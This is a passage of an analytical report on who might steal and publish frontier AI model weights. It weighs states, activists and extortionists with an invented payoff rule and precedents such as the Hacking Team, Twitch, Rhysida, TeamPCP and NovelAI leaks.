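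The American government has come close to describing the effect as sabotage. In April 2026 Kratsios said that distillation campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. A government that holds this view would welcome open releases that weaken the monopoly, but that doesn't mean it ordered them. The agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is not a claim that it did.

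No one took any weights in these campaigns, so they are at best indirect evidence of what China would do with stolen ones. If anything, they suggest that China has little reason to publish stolen weights. Chinese companies can already put pressure on American prices by releasing their own models, which also brings them customers and prestige. A stolen American model that was free and better than anything from Moonshot or Alibaba would take users from those companies too.

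The state most likely to publish a stolen model to damage a rival company would be hostile to the United States, short of chips, without a significant AI industry, and already under heavy sanctions. North Korea fits this description much better than China does. But North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency over the past decade, and a government that needs money this badly might try to sell the model first.

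### Retaliation

The obvious objection is that the United States would retaliate, as it has threatened to do over distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the options included sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies on it, according to the Japanese technology site PC Watch. The September advisory was milder. It recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

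A state that published stolen weights should expect a harsher response than distillation draws. Breaking into a company's network and copying its files is a crime almost everywhere, while distillation breaks a company's terms of use and people disagree about whether it is theft. The harm from publication would also be sudden and public, and the victim's government would be under pressure to respond.

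Punishment is probably harsher for publishing more important models. Suppose that a state with X = 1 publishes an ordinary model, the damage is worth 6 to the state, and the punishment is 3. Publishing a model with serious uses in cyberattacks or weapons development might do damage worth 12, but the punishment might be 15 if the United States treats the publication as an attack on national security. The state would publish the first model, because 6 is more than 3 + 1, and keep the second secret, because 12 is less than 15 + 1. Retaliation could therefore deter the most harmful publications but do little to prevent the rest.

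Retaliating by stealing and publishing one of the guilty country's models would be less of a threat. North Korea has no frontier model to lose. China has leading developers, but anyone can already download Kimi K3. The threat would work only against a country whose companies keep their best models closed, or have unreleased models much better than their public ones.

### Arming weaker enemies

Publication also arms the state's weaker enemies, and its advantage over them may matter more to its survival than its distance from the leader.

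How much this harms the state depends on what its enemies could already use. North Korea's main adversaries are the United States, South Korea and Japan, whose governments and companies can already pay for the best American models. Publication would save them some money but would hardly make them more dangerous to North Korea, so H is small. This is another reason North Korea is an unusually plausible publisher.

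Publishing a stolen model would do more harm to a government that mostly fears people who cannot get such models from their developers. For example, a government facing an insurgency would give the insurgents abilities that the developer had denied them, provided that they could rent the hardware to run the model. The government could instead pass the model privately to an ally, but that would do almost no damage to the developer's business.

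## The case that activists would publish to end closed AI

An activist who believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone gains nothing by stealing a model and keeping it secret, because the public would still have to use it through the developer's service. This activist would steal the model in order to publish it, whereas a thief who wants money might publish it after failing to sell it.

Activists also have less reason to wait than other thieves. An activist may want to publish mainly because neither a court order nor a later change of mind can take the model back. Waiting gives the police more time to find the files before anyone else has them.

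### The rule applied to an activist

A thief publishes if wD + I + R > X + P, where I is the value of publication to a cause. Suppose that an activist puts I at 4. The exclusive value X is zero, and so is R, since the activist is not building a reputation for extortion. To keep the case simple, the activist doesn't care about damaging the company either, so w is zero. The punishment would be 10 and there is one chance in five that investigators identify the culprit, so P is 2. The comparison is 4 against 2, and the activist publishes. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. P includes the punishment for the theft itself, because this activist would not have stolen the model for any other purpose.)

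The result for a state depended heavily on how many chips it had, but an activist's computing power makes no difference. An activist who could never run the model has just as much reason to publish it as one who could.

An employee of the developer may not need to break in. But the company will have a list of the people who could access the weights, and the list may be short. If the chance of identification is one in two, P is 5, and valuing the cause at 4 is no longer enough reason to publish. An employee with a grievance could also value the damage to the employer at 2, which brings the total to 6, and would then publish.

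Some activists would also accept punishment, or even want a public trial. The risk of prison does much less to deter them.

### Why someone might think a leak is right

One justification is older than today's language models. Swartz (2008), in *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, complained that a few publishers had locked up the world's scientific heritage, and called sharing it "a moral imperative". Aaron Swartz was an American programmer who campaigned for free access to information. (The attribution is disputed. According to a note on a 2016 online copy of the manifesto, the editor of Swartz's collected writings considers the authorship contentious.)

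Much of the manifesto addresses insiders such as students, librarians and scientists, who can already read the journals. Swartz tells them that they have a duty to share this access "with the world". He praises people without access for "sneaking through holes and climbing over fences". The manifesto presents these acts as civil disobedience and ends by urging readers to upload journals to file-sharing networks. In 2011 American prosecutors charged Swartz over the mass download of academic articles from JSTOR, a digital library. Swartz never published the articles, and died by suicide in 2013 before the case came to trial.

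An activist who applied the manifesto to model weights would have to add an argument, most likely that closed models charge the public for something made from its own work. Models learn from text written by millions of people, most of whom were not asked or paid for its use. The manifesto's phrase for what publishers do, "private theft of public culture", would suit that argument well. The comparison between journal articles and model weights is weaker on harm, because a journal article can seldom be used to do much damage. The manifesto does not address information that is dangerous to share.

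Fear of concentrated power is a second motive, and large companies have expressed a version of it in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July that Microsoft organised. One copy lists 25 signers, including Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla. The number had reached 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and OpenAI had joined. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days after the letter.

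The signers argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data instead of depending on one supplier. They say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also warn that relying on a small number of closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Many of the signers have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models.

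The signers do not call for theft. They want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They describe "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern that the law should address, and they concede that open weights carry real risks. Still, an activist could accept their warning about a few providers and ignore the rest. Stealing and publishing a closed model would also prove the signers' point that such models "can be breached".

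The third motive is attachment to a particular model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, restored it within a day after users protested, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition that users started twelve days before the second retirement, calls the decision "the silencing of a voice" and describes the model as a source of comfort and, for many, a friend. It asks OpenAI to release the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, "with appropriate safety measures". This too is a request to the owner, and it does not encourage anyone to take the files.

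That petition had only 463 signatures. A larger one asking OpenAI to reinstate the model had 21,900 by mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Most people who missed GPT-4o apparently wanted it back in ChatGPT, and few of them could have run the weights themselves. But one person with access and strong feelings would be enough for a leak. That person might also think the theft fairly harmless, since a retired model earns its developer little and newer models are more capable.

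### Hacking Team and Twitch

There is no known case of an activist stealing a frontier model and publishing it. The closest precedents are leaks of other companies' software.

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015 someone using the name Phineas Fisher published more than 400 gigabytes of its files, including internal emails and about 80% of the spyware's source code, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*. The leaker announced the hack from the company's own Twitter account. Investigators never established whether Phineas Fisher was one person or a group.

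The stated motive was political. In a guide that Motherboard (2016) describes, Phineas Fisher accused the company of helping governments spy on journalists and activists, and called leaks of this sort the real "ethical hacking". Fisher estimated that the work took about 100 hours over six weeks, and boasted that "one person can undo years of a multimillion dollar company's work".

The boast was premature, because Hacking Team, which Phineas Fisher had hoped would go out of business, was still operating more than eight months later and survived until 2020. The leak was more successful at exposing the company. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that had been investigating Hacking Team, said the documents confirmed its findings about sales to repressive governments, such as those of Ethiopia and Sudan.

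The activist who leaked Hacking Team's code objected to governments spying on people, but criminals and spies later used it. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* describes how a previously unknown software flaw from the leak ended up in exploit kits, which are ready-made packages that criminals use to break into computers. Years later, the security company Kaspersky found an espionage campaign using malware based heavily on the leaked code. The malware sat in the chip that starts the computer, so reinstalling the operating system did not remove it. SecurityWeek's *China-Linked Hackers Used UEFI Malware in North Korea-Themed Attacks* connects the campaign to China and reports that the targets were organisations with an interest in North Korea.

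Phineas Fisher mainly wanted to expose and punish one company, a motive that belongs under wD in the rule more than under I. The emails served that purpose because they revealed the company's customers. Model weights would reveal very little about how an AI company behaves, so an activist looking for a scandal would do better to steal its correspondence.

The leak from Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming site, is closer to the case of closed AI. In October 2021 an anonymous user of the 4chan message board posted a link to 125 gigabytes of Twitch's data, including source code from almost 6,000 internal repositories. That summer, automated accounts had flooded streamers' chats with abuse. The Record's *Twitch source code and business data leaked on 4chan* (2021) quotes the leaker, who called Twitch's community a "toxic cesspool" and wanted "to foster more disruption and competition". An activist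 could give the same reason for publishing a closed model, since competitors could then offer it too.

Twitch (2021) blamed an error in a server's configuration and said that the effect on customers was minimal. The leak does not seem to have produced any serious competitor. A streaming site depends on its audience, its streamers and many servers, none of which come with its source code. Model weights are much more useful on their own than source code. A hosting company that downloaded a stolen model and was willing to ignore the law could offer the same answers as the developer on the same day. A similar leak could therefore probably do more harm to an AI company than it did to Twitch.

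### The Grand Theft Auto VI leaks

Both leakers explained themselves, and it is tempting to take them at their word. A more recent case is a reason for caution. In August 2026 someone calling themselves CyberLeek began to publish footage of Grand Theft Auto VI, an unreleased video game made by Rockstar Games, which belongs to Take-Two Interactive. (An earlier leak of the same game, in 2022, was a separate crime. The hacker responsible pleaded guilty to cybercrimes, as Shepard (2026), in *GTA 6 Hacker Pleads Guilty To Cybercrimes After Infamous 2022 Leak*, reports.)

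CyberLeek presented the leaks as a protest against Rockstar's decision to sell GTA 6 without a disc, under the slogan "No Disc, No Peace". In the manifesto, CyberLeek also attacked publishers for releasing unfinished games and for shutting down game servers while keeping customers' money, according to 80 Level's *GTA 6 Leaker "Will Not Stop" Until Take-Two Apologize and "Do Better"*. These complaints are common among players, and people unconnected to the leaks have campaigned on them.

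But CyberLeek was also promoting a cryptocurrency token. The security company SOCRadar reports that the token and the website were apparently set up around 14 and 15 August, a few days before the first footage came out. The leaked videos carried cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and one watermark read "Trading volume/price is how CL measures your support" (Parreno, 2026, *Cyberleek Has Been Punished For Spoiling A GTA 6 Cutscene*). According to Bitdefender's *CyberLeek* (2026), followers could send tokens to vote on what came out next, and CyberLeek offered advertising space alongside future leaks, in one case for $165,000. On 27 August, *GTA 6 Leaks May Finally Be Over Following $250K Cash-Out* (Koepp, 2026) reported that the group had taken out more than $250,000.

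Security researchers were unimpressed by the manifesto. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, advising people to "separate stated motive from observed behavior". She thought criminals who talk about principle while collecting money are usually saying what they expect an audience to like.

CyberLeek's failure to publish the game is more telling than the token. The leaker claimed to have a playable copy, and someone who sincerely wanted players to own the game could have put it online on the first day. Instead, CyberLeek released short clips for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Cyberleek threatens full GTA 6 build leak unless Take-Two apologizes* reports that in October the leaker threatened to publish the full game unless Take-Two apologised and issued a physical edition. CyberLeek also tied the game's release to the token reaching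 a total value of $30 million, but the token crashed. GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar wins without doing anything as Cyberleek retreats after meme coin crashes* reports that CyberLeek gave up on 14 October without publishing the game and said the ending would stay secret to spare players, "who did nothing wrong".

Under the rule, a sincere activist has an X of zero, but CyberLeek behaved like someone whose X was well above zero. The same test would work on a thief of model weights. A manifesto about open AI may well be honest if the thief posts it with all the files, but it probably isn't if the thief posts it with a sample of the model's answers and a way to send money.

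The motives could also have been mixed. Bitdefender notes that CyberLeek never asked Take-Two for money, as an ordinary extortionist would have done. For a thief who cares about a cause and also needs money, a token of this kind is an additional reason to publish that the rule leaves out. Excitement about a model might be harder to sell than excitement about a game, though, because fans will watch a short clip of a game, while a fragment of a model's weights does nothing.

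### Whether an activist could get the files

Banerjee objected to the activist case mainly because hacktivists would be very unlikely to manage such a theft. The precedents mostly support this. Phineas Fisher broke into a fairly small company, and Twitch had left a server open by mistake. A leading AI developer knows its weights are worth stealing and is a much harder target.

Activists with the necessary skills are also scarce. Isosceles' *Phineas Fisher, Hacktivism, and Magic Tricks* observes that people hack for money or for governments far more often than for social change. Phineas Fisher published guides in the hope of starting a movement, but little came of it. Anyone could read the technical information, but most people lacked the political motivation and the willingness to commit crimes. Such intrusions are also less likely to succeed now than they were ten or twenty years ago.

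That assessment predates AI models that can search for software flaws on their own, which could make up for much of an activist's lack of skill. The July letter assumes that attackers use advanced AI, and Kaiser listed AI models among the possible thieves. Developers can use the same tools to find flaws in their own software, usually before the public gets access to the tools, so it isn't clear which side gains more.

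An insider is the more serious possibility. Kapko quotes a researcher who thought Take-Two was treating the Grand Theft Auto leak as the work of an insider, someone who could have copied the game to a cloud service or carried it out on a drive.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access to a model's weights. Suppose that 2,000 employees have access, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. If only 50 employees have access, it is about 0.5%. The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, but a leak requires only one willing employee, so a developer can greatly reduce the risk by giving few people access.

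The publicly known opinions of these employees suggest that few of them would want to publish a model. Willison describes a second open letter from July 2026, in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast are unlikely to give a frontier model to every competitor. Employees who care most about openness can also work for a company that releases its weights, and many probably do.

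### Whether an activist would release a dangerous model

People can support openness without wanting everything published. The users who petitioned for GPT-4o asked for safety measures. Stop Killing Games, a players' rights campaign that shares some of CyberLeek's stated aims, publicly condemned the leaker and warned that unlawful tactics undermine honest campaigns, according to LevelUp's *GTA VI leaker mocks game's 100% digital release*. Supporters of open-weight models have the same reason to worry, because governments might restrict lawful releases too if criminals used a stolen model in a serious attack.

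The term H can represent this reluctance. For a state, H was the harm from arming its enemies, but for an activist it can be any harm to other people that the activist would regret. If I is 4 and P is 2, an activist who expects H to be 3 leaves the model alone, because P + H is 5, which is more than I. If the model is old and H is only 0.5, P + H falls to 2.5 and the activist publishes.

The activist's estimate of H depends on whom they trust. Most warnings about misuse of a closed model come from its developer, which profits from keeping it closed, so a convinced opponent of the company may dismiss them. The activist may also accept the July letter's argument that wide access helps defenders, and conclude that publication would do more good than harm. Phineas Fisher published working spyware even though it was foreseeable that other people would use it. Few people have such conviction, but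 those who do are also the most likely to attempt a theft.

Activists who hesitate would tend to choose older and weaker models. GPT-4o would suit them well, because thousands of people have asked for it back and publishing it would add little to what criminals can already download. Anyone who believes the warnings about the newest frontier model would be much less likely to choose it.

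## The case that an unpaid extortionist would publish

A thief who wants money can ask the developer to pay for keeping the weights off the internet. Criminals already extort companies this way on a large scale with other stolen files. Ransomware gangs run leak sites, where they name companies that haven't paid and publish their files. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims on these sites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. Unlike an activist, an extortionist hopes not to publish, because the money comes from the victims who pay.

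### How leak extortion works

The thief copies the files and shows the victim some proof, such as a sample or a list of file names. The thief then demands payment by a deadline, and the two often haggle over the price. If the victim refuses to pay, the thief has to decide whether to publish the files as threatened, even though the threat has already failed to bring in money.

Gangs often encrypt the victim's files as well as stealing them, and sell the key. A victim who buys a key can check that it works by opening the files. More and more gangs now only steal, which is quicker and takes less work, according to *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. A victim of theft alone is paying for a promise to delete the stolen files, and can't check whether the thief has deleted them.

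Victims are often unsure whether anyone took their data, and attackers find it hard to estimate what the data is worth (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*). *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models the problem as a signalling game, in which the victim has to respond to a message from an attacker who may be bluffing.

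Model weights would leave less room for bluffing. A thief could send the developer a few thousand of the weights to compare with its own files. The thief could also roughly estimate the model's value from the developer's reported sales. But the developer still couldn't tell how many copies the thief had made or who else had one.

### What the victim would pay

Let L be the developer's loss if the weights leak, q0 the chance of a leak if it refuses to pay, and q1 the chance of a leak if it pays. Paying reduces the expected loss from q0L to q1L, so it is worth at most

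(q0 − q1)L.

In an invented example, a leak would cost the developer $1 billion, and paying the extortionist would cut the chance of a leak from 0.9 to 0.4. The most the developer should pay is (0.9 − 0.4) × $1 billion, or $500 million. The true limit is lower, because paying may break the law and may attract other extortionists.

In February 2024, police forces from several countries took over the systems of LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, and found that it still had data from victims who had paid for deletion. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says many professionals had advised victims to pay LockBit because they assumed the gang had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

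Two cases from 2026 are similar. In June, a new group called Icarus stole millions of customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected companies. Later that year, somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that extorts law firms. The chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases private.

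These cases don't give a value for q1, because keeping files isn't the same as publishing them. Coveware also accepts that the old advice looked reasonable from short-term results. Still, a copy that a gang keeps can leak years later, through a rival, a police raid or a quarrel among its members. If the developer thinks that q1 is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the most it should pay falls from $500 million to $100 million. Coveware says that payment to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility" (quoted in SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*).

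Most victims have apparently reached the same conclusion. The table shows how many paid when attackers stole data without encrypting anything. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Coveware's own cases, including one reported in TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. The others concern Cl0p, a gang that robs many companies at once through a flaw in software they all use. Coveware (2026) estimated the 2021 figure, and the later Cl0p figures come from Veeam, which owns Coveware.

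| Theft-only extortion | Share of victims that paid |
|---|---|
| Cl0p's Accellion campaign, 2021 | about 25% |
| Cl0p's GoAnywhere campaign, 2023 | close to 20% |
| Cl0p's MOVEit campaign, 2023 | about 2.5% |
| Cl0p's Cleo campaign, 2024 | none |
| Coveware's cases, third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware's cases, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Coveware's cases, third quarter of 2026 | just over 20% |

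Coveware regards the latest increase as ordinary variation. The security company GuidePoint found a similar rate across all its ransomware negotiations, including those that involved encryption. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of its 29 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, compared with half of 18 clients a year earlier. The 2026 rate is based on only about six payments, so the exact figure means little.

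A gang with many victims can make money even if only a small share of them pay. MOVEit affected more than 2,000 organisations, so a 2.5% payment rate means about 50 payers, twice as many as Accellion would have produced if it had exactly 100 victims. Someone who steals one company's weights has only one possible payer.

But the average victim is a poor guide to how an AI developer would respond. Cl0p's victims often lost business records that were embarrassing but replaceable. The Silent Ransom Group stole confidential files from law firms, and a few firms paid enough to push Coveware's average payment to nearly $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. Frontier weights are worth much more to their owner than a list of contacts, so a developer might take even a doubtful promise to keep them secret seriously.

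### Why a thief might publish for nothing

Publishing the model after a victim refuses to pay earns nothing and rules out a later sale, so the main financial reason to do it is to make later victims believe the next threat. Under the earlier rule, a thief publishes if wD + I + R > X + P. For a thief interested only in money, w and I are zero, so the reputation gained, R, must be greater than the exclusive value lost, X, plus the added expected punishment, P. If X = 1 and P = 2, the thief publishes when R is 4 but not when R is 2.

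This also matters to the victim, because q0 depends on what the thief would gain by publishing. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a general introduction to the subject, defines the credibility of a threat as, in practice, the probability that a player will carry it out. A developer that knew R was only 2 would expect no deliberate leak and would have little reason to pay. The thief would therefore want the developer to believe that R was at least 4.

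A repeat gang has an R above zero because it has future victims. Suppose it expects to rob 100 more companies, and publishing one victim's files raises the share that pay from 15% to 20%. The median payment reported by Coveware for the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, so five extra payments of that size would bring in $2 million. That is enough to justify publishing most stolen files, because hardly anyone else would buy a company's old invoices and the gang is already wanted for other crimes. This is probably why gangs publish so readily.

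The $2 million that the gang's reputation gains in this example is small next to what frontier weights might sell for. Banerjee doubted that a state would really pay $100 million for them, but even $10 million would be five times the reputational gain. A gang with any serious hope of a sale would therefore do better to keep the weights secret after the developer refuses to pay. It has more reason to publish once other buyers have also refused, or once the model has aged. The fame of leaking a frontier model could also make R, the gain in reputation, much larger than it is for an ordinary victim.

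A thief who plans only one extortion has no future victims to impress, so R is zero. This thief would never publish for financial reasons, but might do so out of anger at the developer. Game theorists have extended this reasoning to repeat offenders in the chain-store paradox. If everyone knows that a gang will rob exactly ten companies, the gang gains nothing by publishing the tenth company's files. The tenth company knows this and won't pay, whatever happened to the ninth. Publishing the ninth company's files is then pointless as well, and the same argument applies back to the first. Real gangs escape the paradox because nobody knows which victim will be the last, and because some gangs might publish out of spite.

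A gang also needs victims to believe that it will publish their files if they refuse to pay and delete them if they pay. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which models ransom negotiation as a bargaining game, has separate terms for the credibility of the attacker's threat and the victim's trust in the attacker. In the payment formula, a credible threat raises q0, while trust that the gang will delete the files lowers q1. Publishing an unpaid victim's files makes the threat more credible but doesn't build that trust. Cl0p's record suggests that a credible threat isn't enough, since it kept leaking the files of companies that refused to pay and its payment rate still fell to zero.

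New groups are less credible. GuidePoint Security concluded from its cases that small, opportunistic and immature groups are substantially more likely to deceive victims and to extort them again after payment. Of the 117 groups that Pogorelec counts, 42 had never listed a victim before that quarter. A group that can easily change its name loses little when it fails to carry out a threat. Even an established name may not identify who is behind a demand. When someone using the name of the ShinyHunters gang broke into Cl0p's leak site in September 2026 and demanded money and an apology, researchers wondered whether a rival had borrowed the name.

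### The Mistral auction

The theft from Mistral in May 2026 is the closest publicly known case of an AI company facing this situation. A group called TeamPCP had hidden malicious code in TanStack, a set of free programming tools, to steal passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. It then advertised about 450 of Mistral's repositories on a criminal forum. According to TechRadar, the $25,000 price was negotiable, only one buyer would get the files, and Mistral could be that buyer. If nobody bought them within a week, the group would release everything for free.

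Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the advertisement for this source code listed names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" but included no sample to download. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's infrastructure. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. It told reporters that the intruders had got into a code management system, but that the affected data was not part of its core repositories.

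The week ran out around 20 May, and no free release seems to have followed. *Mistral AI menacé par une fuite de 450 dépôts privés* (Durand, 2026) still described the leak as a risk on 22 June, more than a month after the theft. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that on 17 September someone posted an advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum. This was the material that Amir thought looked like the material from May.

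If it was the same code, TeamPCP probably hadn't released it, because few people would try to sell files that anyone could download. The group may have been bluffing. It may also have sold the files to its single buyer, who was now reselling them, or shared them with another gang. No sale or payment has become public, so the reason is unknown.

TeamPCP had a reason to carry out its threat because it extorted more than one victim. Within days of the Mistral advertisement, it was also asking $95,000 for 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Hackread. But Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) cites a Google researcher's estimate that the group earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars from extortion with the passwords and keys it had stolen. TeamPCP also let ShinyHunters use its stolen data in return for a share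 of the ransoms, but ShinyHunters kept the money. A Google analyst had been inside TeamPCP since March, and Australian police arrested two alleged members in August.

Code stolen from another victim of the TanStack attack did appear online. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker copied about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, on 22 May. In August someone tried to use a password-like key from the stolen code, with little success. The code appeared on a forum on 16 September, the day before the second Mistral advertisement. Whoever had the files may have published them only after failing to find a better use.

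CrowdSec (2026) said that the code "cannot really harm" the company because its service depends on a large network of users. It also said that much of the code had changed in four months. In the formula, L was small, so CrowdSec would have had little reason to pay for silence.

### CD Projekt, Nvidia and Insomniac

In February 2021 hackers gave CD Projekt, a Polish video game company, 48 hours to come to an agreement. *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold* (Ehrhardt, 2021) reports that the company announced it would not negotiate, and that the hackers apparently leaked the source code of Gwent, a free card game. They auctioned the code of the company's two big games, The Witcher 3 and Cyberpunk 2077, with bids starting at $1 million and an immediate sale price of $7 million. A group that tracks malware reported that someone had bought it, though nobody showed who the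 buyer was or how much they paid.

The CD Projekt hackers published the code for Gwent, which was probably worth least, and kept the rest to sell. The leak made their threat more believable while giving up little that they could have sold. Whether they later sold the rest is less certain, because a gang that had found no buyer would still have had a reason to announce a sale. That June, CD Projekt said it believed that data from the attack was circulating online.

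In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data from Nvidia. It told Nvidia to remove a restriction that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, and then to make its graphics drivers open source. It threatened to publish the designs of Nvidia's recent chips if the company refused. Nvidia didn't give in by the deadline. Lapsus$ had already put employees' credentials and some source code online, but it doesn't seem to have published the complete chip designs.

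An extortionist who wanted AI models to be public could not just demand that a developer publish the stolen model. Obeying would make the loss certain (q1 = 1), so in the earlier example it would be worth (0.9 − 1) × $1 billion, or minus $100 million. Lapsus$ avoided this problem by asking for the drivers and threatening to publish something more valuable. An AI extortionist could likewise demand the release of a retired model such as GPT-4o and threaten to publish the newest one.

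The theft from Insomniac Games, an American studio owned by Sony, is the clearest case of a gang carrying out its threat. In December 2023 a ransomware gang called Rhysida offered Insomniac's files to a single buyer for 50 bitcoins, then about $2 million, with a deadline of seven days. When the deadline passed, Rhysida published more than 1.3 million files, including material from an unreleased Wolverine game and employees' personal documents. It had done much the same to the British Library a few weeks before.

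Rhysida's terms were very similar to TeamPCP's. Each group offered what it had stolen to a single buyer and said it would release it for free if it hadn't sold within a week. Across all four thefts, only Rhysida is known to have published most of what it took soon after the deadline. The difference between Rhysida and TeamPCP fits the idea that reputation matters, since Rhysida ran a continuing extortion business with its own leak site, while TeamPCP mostly sold what it stole on forums. But two cases aren't enough to establish that.

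### What would be different about model weights

A model's size would not be much of an obstacle. Rhysida published about 1.67 terabytes from Insomniac, slightly more than the entire Kimi K3 download. Cl0p has used torrents, which let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so the gang doesn't have to send every copy itself.

More importantly, weights are useful only as a complete set. A gang with a million documents can keep up the pressure by publishing a few each week, as CyberLeek did with clips of Grand Theft Auto VI, but a thief with one model has to publish all of it or none, and publishing all of it ends the extortion. A thief who had stolen several models could get round this by publishing an old or small one first, as CD Projekt's attackers did with Gwent. So the first model leaked this way might not be the developer's best.

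The developer's government would also press it not to pay. The US Treasury has warned since 2020 that a company can break sanctions law by paying a ransom to a sanctioned group, even if it doesn't know whom it is paying. This is a serious risk for a developer whose weights have been stolen, because anyone able to steal them may well work for a state, and North Korea's hackers are under sanctions. Paying might not keep the theft quiet either, since Coveware notes that it rarely removes a victim's legal duty to report a breach.

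Governments can raise P as well. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide extorted about $4.4 million in bitcoin from Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. About a week after the attack, DarkSide announced that it was closing, and in June American authorities recovered most of the bitcoins. If the response to a leaked frontier model raised P from 2 to 6, a gang with R = 4 and X = 1 would not publish, because P + X would be 7. But a gang that the FBI was already hunting for the theft might think it had little more to lose by publishing.

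L doesn't include the harm to everyone else. Suppose that a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $4 billion, for example through cyberattacks by criminals using the model. With q0 = 0.9 and q1 = 0.4, payment is worth at most $500 million to the developer but $2.5 billion to society. A government might then want the developer to pay more than it would choose to, or might make the payment itself. But other gangs would learn from a payment that large that model weights are worth stealing, so governments that think about future thefts have a good reason to forbid it.

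This kind of harm has a precedent. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Bidders offered very little, and in April 2017 the group published many of the tools for free. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including computers at many British hospitals. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, and the auction may have been a cover for a state that always meant to publish the tools.

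WannaCry also hit Russia hard. Many Russian-speaking gangs avoid Russian targets, because the authorities tend to leave them alone as long as their victims are foreign. A gang that published a powerful model could not control who used it or against whom, and might lose that protection if someone used the model to attack Russian companies.

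## Who published the AI models that have leaked, and why

The precedents for all three motives involve other stolen files, such as films, spyware, games and company records. Model weights have also leaked, most notably in three cases between October 2022 and January 2024. Hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company, and released its image model. The other two models, from Meta and Mistral, apparently leaked through people who had permission to use them. Nobody has publicly identified any of the leakers, so their motives are largely guesswork.

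### NovelAI, October 2022

On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added a model that generates anime pictures to NovelAI, its subscription service, for $10 to $25 a month. Anlatan had made the model by training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, on a large collection of anime pictures. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that hackers released the model and its training code three days after the launch. Anlatan said the intruders had got into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Links to a torrent of the files soon circulated on 4chan.

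Anlatan spent the following weeks trying to get copies removed. A takedown request published by GitHub (2022) on 30 November lists one repository and 23 copies made by other users. The repository contained some of Anlatan's server code and links to download the leaked files. Anlatan complained that this was the second time it had caught the same user. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* includes another request from the company, dated 22 November. But a 4.27-gigabyte file labelled "NovelAI Leak", which the Hugging Face user SurpassHR shared in *ModelBackup*, was still there about two years after the upload.

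The model also spread by being merged into other models. Hobbyists often merge two image models of the same design by averaging their weights, number by number. If someone merges the leaked model half and half with another, and two more people in turn do the same with the result, the leaked model contributes an eighth of the final mixture. Few people keep track of what goes into these mixtures, so nobody can reliably count the models descended from the leak. In one Hugging Face discussion, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of an anime model said that the leaked model was not its base but might be in the mixture. The maker had forgotten which models had gone into it.

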